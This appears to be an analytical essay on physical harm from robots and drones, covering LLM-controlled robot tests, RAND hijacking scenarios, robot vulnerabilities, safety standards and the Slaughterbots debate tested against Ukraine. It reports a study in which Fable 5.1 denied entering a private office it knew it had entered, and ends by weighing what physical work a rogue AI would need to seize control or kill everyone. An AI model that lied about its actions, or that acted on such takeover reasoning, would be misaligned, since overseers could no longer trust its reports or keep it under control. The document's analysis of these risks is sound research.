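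The models often failed to complete the trials they attempted. Astra completed 60 of 97 and Fable 34 of 80. A third model, MolmoAct2, completed only 6 of 71. It never refused, but it has no means of refusing in words, as Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes. MolmoAct2 is harmless because it lacks skill, so it will become dangerous as it improves, whereas Fable might still refuse even if it became more skilled.

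The test used five scenes and one fixed wording for each request. The request about the doll was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a humanlike target, so the result can't show which of the two made Fable refuse. By the arithmetic used earlier for reliability, 20 refusals out of 20 support a true refusal rate of at least 86%, but only for that wording. It is also unclear how much harm a robot adds here, because anyone who wants to put a screwdriver into a toaster can do it by hand. A robot helps an owner with bad intentions mainly if it lets them act from a distance, anonymously or with many robots at once.

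*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe what they would do. They did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, which looks like an accident that better perception might prevent. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had, a problem that better perception won't fix. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures and say that the rates don't reflect the real world. But the gap between what the models wrote and what they did means that an assessor who has only a model's written answers will probably think it safer than it is.

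### RAND's hijacked robots

Vermeer and colleagues are mainly concerned with takeover. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, meaning an attacker who is already inside the home, factory or military base. Their grid, slightly shortened here, sets three kinds of actor against four levels of severity:

| Actor | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
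| Hostile states | Stalk or threaten leaders and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalk or threaten opposing groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Lone or sporadic assaults | One mass-casualty event | None given |

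The grid is a good checklist, and it keeps an assessor from treating a stalker and an army as the same kind of threat. But it contains no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether general warfare is a thousand or a billion times less likely than stalking. It also has no row for an AI system acting alone, although the text twice mentions a misaligned or rogue AI as a possible attacker. A footnote excludes robots that a hostile state builds and sends into war. "General warfare" therefore means war waged with machines that Americans have bought, which leaves out the armed drones that have already killed many people.

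The most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Vermeer and colleagues add that repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced many of the workers who knew how to do them.

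Their central claim is that three features are dangerous in combination: high mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence. A robot with all three could go somewhere, do almost anything there and keep operating without a network connection, whereas a hijacked Roomba can do much less. Such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from an insurgency.

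The claim is convincing about the range of things a robot could do, but the port scenario doesn't really depend on it. Trucks, drones and locomotives need mobility but not dexterity. Dexterity would help with obtaining and loading the explosives, but a few human accomplices could do that too. Onboard computing matters mostly after somebody cuts the network, because until then the attacker can run the AI elsewhere. The combination of these abilities probably matters more because it makes attacks harder to prepare for. Defenders can plan for a runaway truck, but no single plan covers a humanoid that can open valves, carry fuel and attack guards.

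The abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, so Vermeer and colleagues want restrictions that depend on where it works. They would allow a robot vacuum cleaner in homes and offices with few rules, regulate it more closely near vulnerable people or on a military base, and ban it from command centres and the Oval Office. They would ban the sale of armed, generally capable robots for any civilian use. Between these extremes, they borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity, which would limit a robot to the sensors, strength and computing power its job requires and make the manufacturer justify anything more.

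They also give examples of possible rules, such as installing software only at authorised, wired charging stations. That would make it harder to hijack a moving robot, but it wouldn't stop a corrupted update from the manufacturer, which is one of the dangers they raise about Chinese suppliers. Some of the rules are in tension. They suggest banning most wireless reception but would also require receivers for human control, for keep-away signals near refineries and for safe shutdown. These receivers may well be worth having, but each gives an attacker another target.

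Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Experts don't agree on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In most settings, the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks. Few restrictions, if any, would reduce the danger without an economic cost. Bans would be hard to enforce because malicious builders would ignore them, honest builders might follow the wording but evade the purpose, and inspectors couldn't check millions of machines. They reply that designs and standards are cheaper to change now than after the robots have spread. That is a good argument for secure updates and off switches, which are useful even if the worst scenarios never happen, but a weaker one for giving up useful abilities, since the cost starts immediately and the size of the benefit is unknown.

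Press coverage has mostly repeated the scenarios. The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025), written about an earlier version, adds a helpful comparison with the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted airports and health services with no attacker involved. Jackson (2026), writing from elsewhere in RAND, poses a more substantial challenge in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He argues that the debate about AI has concentrated on the extremes of abundance and extinction and neglected the futures in between. He expects frequent accidents that each cost from millions to billions of dollars and fall well short of a national catastrophe.

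Jackson borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a system with many closely linked parts, failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and leave too little time to intervene. This gives an assessor a reason not to put all the effort into the right-hand column of Vermeer and colleagues' grid. It doesn't refute them, because Jackson writes about AI in general and includes robots only as one form of it.

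### Security weaknesses in robots on sale

To take over a robot, an outsider needs a way in, and security researchers have found many. In 2017 Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities in home, business and industrial robots from six manufacturers. In 2022 the company Cynerio disclosed five in a robot that carries medicines and linen around hospitals, and the manufacturer issued fixes. In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a serious flaw in robot dogs and humanoids from Unitree, one of the largest makers of both. An attacker could have used one compromised robot to reach others nearby.

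In 2024 criminals or pranksters also used such weaknesses to take over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shout abuse at the owners through the speakers, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported. This belongs in the mildest cell of RAND's grid, intimidation by individuals. It confirms that people will hijack a household robot if they can. But the vacuum cleaners could chase a dog and do little else physically, so the incident doesn't show what the same people would do with a humanoid.

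Counts of vulnerabilities are a poor measure of risk because they depend on who went looking and which robots researchers could afford to buy, and because many of the flaws never hurt anyone. Shared software matters more for a threat estimate. Robots from one maker tend to run the same software, so a particular flaw is likely to expose either almost no robots or a very large share of them. AgiBot shipped between a third and 44% of the world's new humanoids in the first half of 2026, depending on the count, so a flaw in its software could affect that share of them.

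### How safety engineers assess injury

Engineers who write safety standards usually start by asking how a machine doing its normal job could hurt the person next to it. They consider how severe the injury would be, how often people come within reach, how likely the dangerous event is and whether a person could get out of the way. Unlike RAND's analysts, they can measure much of this.

ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, is a good example. It gives a maximum force for each part of the body, set around the level at which contact starts to hurt. Engineers then work out a safe speed by treating the body part as a spring. The energy of the collision, ½μv², must not exceed the energy that compresses the spring to the permitted force, F²/(2k), so:

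v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here F is the permitted force, k and m_H are the stiffness and effective mass of the body part, and m_R is the effective moving mass of the robot. For a brief blow to the chest, the specification allows 280 newtons and uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. A robot arm with 20 kilograms of moving mass may therefore hit the chest at no more than about 0.49 metres per second.

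The committee wrote the formula for robot arms, but it can also give a rough speed limit for a humanoid. If all 70 kilograms of a humanoid count as moving mass, the limit is about 0.35 metres per second, a quarter of normal walking speed. Padding would raise the limit, and a real collision wouldn't involve the whole body as one rigid block. Still, a humanoid that walks at a useful speed has to avoid bumping into people.

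Cutting the power, the oldest defence in industrial robotics, also works less well on humanoids, because they fall over, whereas a fixed arm with its brakes on stays where it is. The Mint opinion column *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid at a 2026 conference in Beijing that lost its remote connection, collapsed on its back and kept jerking until staff pinned it down to switch it off.

Existing standards leave gaps around such machines. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply in industry. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which was a committee draft in June 2026, is meant to fill the gap for industrial robots. Novanta, a robot parts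 maker that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the project began in July 2025 and has a three-year timetable, which would mean publication in mid-2028.

Even then, the standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public, and it will exclude robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls, including some teleoperated humanoids. A humanoid tidying a bedroom would come under the older standard for personal care robots. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing rules overlook balance, untrained users and the emotional influence that a humanlike machine can have. *Standards and Regulations*, from the trade site Robot Today, calls China the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids. Manufacturers also face too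 many overlapping rules. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026) counts over 30 such safety and security standards for AI-controlled machines, most of them designed for predictable equipment without AI.

General-purpose robots create a deeper problem for this way of working. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a commentary, points out that the latest revision of the industrial robot standard took eight years and rests on the principle that only a particular application can be safe, not a robot as such. An engineer can test an arm that welds one type of car door, but the single model Google released in July 2026 could control three different robot set-ups and had no fixed application to test. RAND prefers specialised robots because of worries about hijacking, but using them would also make the safety engineer's job easier.

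### Injury records

Records of past injuries are the strongest evidence available, though they mostly concern older machines. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017, or 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83%. In 78% of the deaths, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. This fits with what *The Case for Physical AI Safety* argues, that for decades the main danger from robots has been a failure to detect collisions. Layne searched reports for keywords and may have missed some deaths, but even several times as many would be a small number.

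These deaths happened when most robots stood behind fences and only trained staff came near them. They can't be used to estimate a death rate for humanoids around children, and they provide almost no evidence about deliberate attacks. If a type of attack hasn't happened in ten years, its annual probability could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. No one has yet caused mass casualties by hijacking commercial robots, but that is weak reassurance because the robots that RAND worries about barely exist.

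Self-driving cars have better records because their operators know how far they have driven. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, where they would have expected 26 from human drivers. Waymo had an interest in the result, but insurance claims are harder to manipulate than a demonstration. But a low average doesn't rule out a fault that affects every car at once. Madhok reports in *Insuring physical AI* that Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 after some entered closed construction zones on freeways and kept driving at speed, though nobody reported an injury.

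### How DeepMind frames robot safety

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), an article in a newsletter with ties to Google DeepMind, starts with a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee and make beds. It treats reliability as the core need. If a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and does what its operators intend 99% of the time, it makes 100 mistakes a day, which the article says could be deadly in a hospital.

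That figure counts all mistakes, and most will be harmless, such as dropping a pillowcase. To estimate injuries, an assessor also needs to know what share of mistakes hurt someone. If it were one in 100,000, a single robot would injure a resident about every three years, and a thousand robots would injure about one a day.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its layers of semantic, physical and operational safety to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together hard to get through. Semantic safety means understanding a situation, such as recognising that a child near an electrical socket is in danger. If three layers each missed 10% of hazards independently, only one hazard in a thousand would get past all of them. In practice a single problem can weaken every layer, and layers that rely on the same camera will tend to fail together. Știrile ProTV's *Google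 își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* cites tests by Robocurve in which robots exceeded an accepted level of risk 27% of the time, and 88% when the researchers degraded the camera images.

Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also reports progress in detecting people, describing a model that stops a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes only when the area is clear. DeepMind had earlier cautioned that a similar feature was not a guaranteed safety-rated system, which is a much higher standard. Safety functions on industrial robots are commonly required to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or a thousand robots running continuously for 125 days. Engineers normally calculate the rate from the known failure rates of switches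 and circuits instead, but nobody has comparable figures for a neural network's outputs.

In November 2026 Google said that its next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, completed tasks safely around people 43% more often, according to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*. An assessor would want to know the starting rate. If it were 50%, a relative gain of 43% would raise it to about 72%, while a gain of 43 percentage points would raise it to 93%. Both rates would be too low for a robot that passes a toddler twenty times a day.

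### A calculation with invented inputs

An assessor can combine these kinds of evidence in a simple product:

H = N × e × a × h

N is the number of robots in use, e the share exposed to the same attack, a the share of those exposed robots that are able to do the harm, and h the average harm per able robot after the defences have had their effect. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a country has 10 million robots and that each able robot causes 0.1 serious injuries, because somebody stops nine out of ten in time. Two analysts who accept both figures could still disagree about the shares:

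| | 1% of exposed robots able | 10% of exposed robots able |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of robots exposed | 100 injuries | 1,000 injuries |
| 10% of robots exposed | 1,000 injuries | 10,000 injuries |

The analysts differ tenfold on each of two inputs, so their results differ a hundredfold. Both could be reasonable, since there is little evidence on either share. They could argue at length about how dangerous robots are without noticing that they agree on half of the calculation.

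If all four inputs were uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate could be up to 10,000 times too high or too low. Independent errors partly cancel, so a factor of about 100 either way is a fairer summary. The share exposed is probably the easiest input to improve, because a manufacturer can look up how many of its robots run a given software version.

The two shares must also refer to the same robots. Suppose the 10 million consist of 9 million vacuum cleaners, of which 10% are exposed to hacking, and 1 million humanoids, of which 1% are exposed, and only the humanoids can cause serious injury. The attacker then has 10,000 dangerous robots. An analyst who pooled both kinds and multiplied the overall averages (9.1% exposed, 10% able to cause serious injury) would get 91,000, about nine times too many.

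The product gives the harm if an attack happens, so the last step is to multiply it by the chance of an attack. If an attack would injure 10,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the average is 100 injuries a year. Ordinary accidents would produce the same average if one robot in 100,000 seriously injured somebody each year. Those accidents would send about 100 people to hospital every year, and engineers could learn from each case. The attack would most likely not happen in a given decade, but if it did, hospitals might have to treat 10,000 people in a day.

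## A dispute tested by events: small armed drones

In 2017 and 2018, experts published opposing claims about small armed drones. Armies have since used millions of these drones in Ukraine, so the claims are easier to check than most estimates of the harm robots could do, which concern robots that barely exist and harm that hasn't happened.

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a nearly eight-minute film. In it, a company boss presents a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge, and swarms of these drones later kill politicians from one party. The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He told Crowder (2017) that he wanted to show how autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "automatically because you can launch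 as many as you want". The producers created the drone entirely with computer graphics, so the film illustrates an argument but doesn't demonstrate a working weapon.

Paul Scharre, who had helped shape the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, replied a month later in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The opening of *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), carried by his think tank, CNAS, calls the film great propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his main argument, that the film makes four assumptions: governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defence works, governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

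Russell and three co-authors answered in January 2018. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces their main argument, which is that a few people can launch almost any number of autonomous weapons because nobody has to supervise each one.

| Question | Russell and his co-authors | Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers build such weapons? | Yes, without research breakthroughs | Agrees that the technology exists |
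| Will anyone mass-produce them? | Yes, unless a treaty prevents it | Doubts that governments will do so for mass killing |
| Can people defend themselves? | Russell knew of no effective defence | Many defences exist, and chicken wire would stop the film's drones |
| Will terrorists get them? | Yes, once factories can legally make them in bulk | Crude ones, yes, but not military ones in large numbers |
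| Would a treaty help? | It would keep large quantities off the market | The underlying technology is too common to stop |

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Scharre disputed the scenario in the film, while Russell defended the general claim that autonomy lets a few people kill many. Evidence can therefore support one position without refuting the other.

### How much the drones do by themselves

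The experts disagreed least about feasibility. Russell thought a good team could take a few months to build a quadcopter that would fly into a building, recognise a particular person and hand them a rose. An armed, miniature, mass-produced version might take less than two years in a wartime crash programme. It would need to be only 90% reliable, or even 50%, far less than a self-driving car has to be.

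The most informative test since then comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which, as a party to the war, has an interest in making its drones look good. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a trial in September 2026 in which seven companies had up to three attempts each. Their drones had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies needed two hits to pass, and six did. If every company's drone hit half the time, each company would have an even chance of passing, and six or more would pass only about 6% of the time. The typical drone therefore probably hit more often than not, which meets Russell's lower standard.

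An armoured vehicle is much easier to pick out than one person's face, though. Each of these drones could also carry at least two kilograms, so none resembled the palm-sized machine in the film. No public test has shown the film's full combination of tiny size, flight through unfamiliar buildings, face recognition and teamwork. Racing drones that fly as well as champion pilots do so on a marked course they have been prepared for. In Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell pointed out that the Turkish company STM advertises face recognition on its Kargu drone, which is about the size of a football. An advertisement is weaker evidence than a trial, however.

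The most common form of autonomy in combat is more limited. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes a function called target lock. A person finds a target and marks it in the camera picture, and software then steers the drone to keep the target in view, even if the radio link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that some drones can also navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, and that people remain largely in control of every system now on the battlefield.

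Campaigners want to regulate autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor data instead of human input. Target lock automates only the engagement, since a person still selects the target. Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 came closer to the definition. Ukraine says that some drones lost their signal, followed a planned route using AI, and armed themselves when they detected a target. People had still chosen the airbases and the kind of target.

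Some older weapons can already find and strike targets on their own if the targets are easy to recognise. Israel's Harop can search an area for up to six hours and dive on a radar that matches its instructions. Independent strikes on people still seem to be rare. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, cites activists who say that armies have used such drones in a few cases but not widely. Activists have no reason to understate the problem, so this is fairly good evidence that people still choose most targets.

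The share of hits that use AI guidance is rising, but nobody outside Ukraine's government can say how fast. The defence ministry claims that such hits increased tenfold between January and September 2026. It gives no starting number, so the increase could be from 0.1% of all hits to 1%, or from 5% to 50%.

Russell correctly predicted that autonomy would spread, but he was wrong about the reason. In 2017 he told Crowder that anyone using a few dozen drones might as well have people fly them, and that autonomy would become necessary only with tens of thousands. In Ukraine even a single drone benefits from autonomy, because Russian jamming often cuts its link to the pilot before it reaches its target. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, had named jamming as an incentive for autonomy in the 2021 discussion with Russell. The reason affects forecasts of timing, because a pressure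 that applies to every drone spreads autonomy much sooner than one that applies only to huge swarms.

Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail an optical fibre. Radio signals can't disrupt the fibre, so a person can keep control to the end. Autonomous flight also has risks. One expert told UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary into the medium term.

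### Production in the millions

In their 2018 response, Russell and his co-authors supported their claim about mass production with the Switchblade, an American drone designed to kill people and already being produced in quantity. With a wingspan of 0.6 metres, it was a weak example of a micro-drone. Ukraine has since provided a much better example of mass production, though not of miniaturisation.

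Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million FPV (first-person view) drones in 2026. These are small drones that a pilot steers through a live camera picture. Firsov reportedly puts the number of bomber and interceptor drones even higher. Taken literally, that would bring the total above 16 million, well beyond Zelensky's 10 million.

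The ministry's purchasing figures need similar care. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries have grown to almost 3.7 times the volume of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, and it covers deliveries to one agency rather than total production. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026), which covers the same statement in more detail, adds that contracts for FPV drones in 2026 already exceed those for all of 2025 by 54%.

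All these numbers come from one side in the war, and none is an independent count. But even if they were ten times too high, Ukraine would still be mass-producing small lethal drones, since even one million a year is mass production.

The drones also account for much of the killing. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95%. Fedorov was calling for an "Army of Robots" at the time, which is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

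Scharre questioned whether governments would make tiny drones *as weapons of mass destruction*, not whether drones would be mass-produced. There is no public sign that any government has made such weapons. Ukraine's drones are bigger than the film's, mostly flown by human pilots, and used against soldiers and equipment. At the end of 2024, the blog post *Drones* concluded that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots, although it had made a precise strike 10 to 100 times cheaper. That fall in cost is probably the most important thing the film's makers got right, and it happened without full autonomy.

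### Jamming, nets and interceptors

Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and he thought engineers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Scharre called the film's portrayal of helplessness a "farce" because the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones.

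The war in Ukraine has shown that countermeasures against drones work, but not for long. Jamming was effective enough that drone makers spent heavily on getting round it, and it became less effective once they introduced target lock and optical fibre. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, describes an attempt to cut the fibre on the ground with a spinning coil of razor wire, though it is unclear whether the device works. Physical barriers like Scharre's chicken wire have done better. Both armies hang nets over roads and fit cages to vehicles, but nets protect only the places they cover.

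Crowder suggested another defence in the 2017 interview, that armies could send drones to fight drones, much as fighter planes attack bombers. Russell replied that the defenders would have to station them nearly everywhere an attack might come. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, follow what happened when Ukraine tried it. The figures are mostly Ukrainian:

| Month in 2026 | Event |
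|---|---|
| March | Interceptor drones fly nearly 55% more missions than in February |
| May | Interceptors have destroyed over 3,500 Russian drones; Russia launches 2,500 in one week |
| June | Russia launches about 350 jet-powered drones |
| July | Russia launches about 1,500 jet-powered drones, and the share of drones that Ukraine stops falls |

Interceptors worked at scale, which contradicts Russell's pessimism, but faster drones reduced the interceptors' benefit within about two months. Harasym and colleagues write that Ukraine now has to refine new interceptors, mass-produce them and build the infrastructure to launch them. The need for launch infrastructure is similar to the problem Russell raised about stationing defences everywhere.

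These drones also don't directly test the film's scenario. The interceptors are mainly used against long-range Shahed-type drones, which are over two metres across and visible to radar. A swarm of palm-sized drones in a city would be harder to detect, but it would also have less range and be easier to stop with a closed window or a net.

Cost may matter more than technology. A Patriot missile costs several million dollars and a Shahed-type drone tens of thousands, so a defender who relies on missiles runs out of money or missiles first. Shaan Shaikh, a missile defence analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Cipher Brief in *The cat and mouse game of preventing drone nightmares* that lasers or high-powered microwaves may be preferable against large numbers of small drones because each interception costs less. Cheap interceptor drones also reduce the cost of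 each interception. But even a good defence lets some drones through. If Ukraine had stopped 90% of the 2,500 launched in that week of May, 250 would still have got past.

Scharre was therefore closer to the truth about whether defences exist. Neither he nor Russell said much about how quickly each side replaces a method that has stopped working, which has mattered most in Ukraine. An army that is at war and has its own drone industry can do that within months, but a city police force that has never faced a drone attack probably can't.

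### Attacks by non-state groups

Scharre thought governments could keep *military* drones away from terrorists, but that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from driving cars into crowds. Russell accepted that small numbers of such weapons could not be stopped. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he explained that he worried legal mass production would make lethal swarms as easy to obtain as assault rifles.

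Small-scale drone attacks began early. Islamic State used small drones as flying bombs, and in 2018 someone tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two exploding drones. On 5 October 2023, drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The Syrian health ministry counted 89 dead, and the government blamed terrorist groups, though none claimed responsibility. Two days later, Hamas used small drones against Israeli observation posts as a minor part of a large coordinated attack.

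The Homs attack shows that drones can cause mass casualties without a swarm of thousands. The Hamas attack counts against Scharre's assumption that terrorists can't coordinate on a large scale, although Hamas governed a territory and had resources that most groups lack. None of these attacks is known to have involved drones that selected their own targets. Nine years without a known terrorist attack by an autonomous swarm is too short a period to rule out a future one.

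Whether terrorists get drone swarms depends on whether swarms become an ordinary product. In the comments on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person doubted that anyone would ever be able to buy killer swarms on Amazon. Another answered that bombs aren't sold on Amazon either, but groups smuggle standard munitions once armies produce them in bulk. The second argument fits the history of guns better, and the supply of drones is growing. But a smuggled FPV drone still needs a trained pilot, so a group with ten pilots can't fly a thousand drones at once. The danger Russell described requires the autonomous software to spread as well as the drones.

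### Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Russell and Kallenborn both think armed swarms could qualify, but for different reasons.

Russell's reason is that if more drones don't require more people, an attacker with a thousand times as many drones can launch an attack a thousand times as large. He imagines somebody buying a couple of hundred thousand Kargu-sized drones and wiping out a city or an ethnic group.

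Kallenborn also argues that existing weapons of mass destruction do great harm that their users can't fully control, as when the wind carries a chemical agent the wrong way. Swarms could be hard to control too, because their drones share information. If 10,000 drones work separately and each has a 0.1% chance of misidentifying its target, about ten will get it wrong. If they share what they see, one drone's mistake could spread to all 10,000. Sharing could also reduce errors, since several drones can check the same target, so the effect depends on the design.

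The two reasons conflict in the worst case. A swarm that reliably killed only members of one ethnic group would be under its owner's control, so it would lack Kallenborn's second property, but by Russell's reasoning it would be among the most dangerous weapons imaginable. Assessors who use the label should say which property they mean.

Critics question whether such swarms are practical. One commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like those in it, which suggested that they weren't that easy to make or that useful. AI-guided strike drones are now in regular use, which weakens this argument, but it still applies to swarms of palm-sized drones that hunt people. A writer for Lawfare argued instead that autonomous weapons are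 inevitable and wouldn't be hard to mass-produce.

Large numbers of drones are not enough for mass destruction. At 10 million drones a year, Ukraine's factories produce the couple of hundred thousand in Russell's example in about a week. Yet drones have not destroyed a city in any week of the war, because Ukraine launches them over weeks, mostly with one pilot per drone, against scattered troops who defend themselves. Software that replaced the pilots would remove one of these limits, and the others would matter less in an attack on civilians.

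### The treaty talks

Russell's model for a treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons are simple to make, he told Crowder, yet nobody mass-produces them, because companies must check their customers and report large orders. A drone treaty would impose the same requirements and have an inspectorate to look for secret factories. The electrical engineer Robert Marks objects in Mind Matters that Syria's government went on killing people with chemical weapons. Russell answers that Syria used small amounts and faced severe consequences, and that the aim is to keep quantities small.

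The comparison with chemical weapons looked better in 2017 than it does now. An inspector can distinguish a nerve agent from a pesticide, but a drone that waits for a pilot to choose a target may have the same motors, camera and processor as one that chooses for itself. Ukraine and Russia have already built factories for piloted drones, and a software change could be enough to let those drones choose their own targets. A treaty could no longer keep the hardware off the market, but it could still discourage companies from selling the software and armies from using it.

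Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. In 2017 Russell said Russia was the most likely to do so and put the chance of a ban within ten years below 50%. Keaten (2021) reported in *Nations renew talks on 'killer robots' as deal hopes narrow* that prospects for a deal were fading.

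The convention's review conference of November 2026 was the best opportunity in five years. An expert group had drafted "elements for an instrument", and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. Ukraine, which relies on these weapons more than almost any other country, was among those that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

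The states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. Russell's ten years end in December 2027, so a ban within that time would almost certainly have to come from outside the convention. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside it. That process could move faster, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

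### Verdicts

| Claim | Made by | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can build drones that finish an attack alone | Russell; Scharre agreed | Borne out, mainly against vehicles |
| A crash programme could produce the film's weapon in under two years | Russell | Open: no such programme is publicly known |
| Small numbers of drones have no use for autonomy | Russell | Refuted by jamming |
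| States will mass-produce small lethal drones | Russell and co-authors | Borne out, though the drones are larger than the film's |
| States will mass-produce them for mass killing | The film; Scharre doubted it | Open, with no public sign of it |
| No effective defence exists | The film; Russell knew of none | Refuted |
| Defences can protect civilians from a large swarm | Implied by Scharre | Open |
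| Terrorists will get crude armed drones regardless | Scharre | Borne out for piloted drones |
| Terrorists will get autonomous swarms | Russell, if production is legal | Open |
| Armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction | Russell and Kallenborn | Open: possible in principle, never shown |
| A treaty would keep large quantities off the market | Russell | Refuted for the hardware, open for the software |
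| A ban by the end of 2027 is less likely than not | Russell | Very likely to be borne out |

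## Whether dangerous AI would need robots

Armed drones still need people to choose most of their targets, and to build, charge and launch them. An AI system that acted against people's wishes would also depend on people at first, because they run its power stations and make its chips. Experts on AI risk disagree about how much protection this gives. Some say an AI wouldn't need robots, since it could act through computers, money and people. Others say it would need robots to keep its own hardware running, so weak robotics delays the worst outcomes. Still others expect capable AI to produce the robots itself, which would make today's machines a poor guide to the threat.

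These arguments mostly leave aside why an AI might turn on people and ask what it could achieve if it did. The possible outcomes require very different amounts of physical work:

| Outcome | Physical work | Could people do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, such as a long power cut or an epidemic | Brief, at a few sites | Yes, a few helpers |
| Lasting control over people | Continuous, across the economy | Yes, mostly in their usual jobs |
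| Killing everyone and surviving | Continuous, across the economy | No |
| Killing everyone and then breaking down | Until the last person is dead | Only at first |

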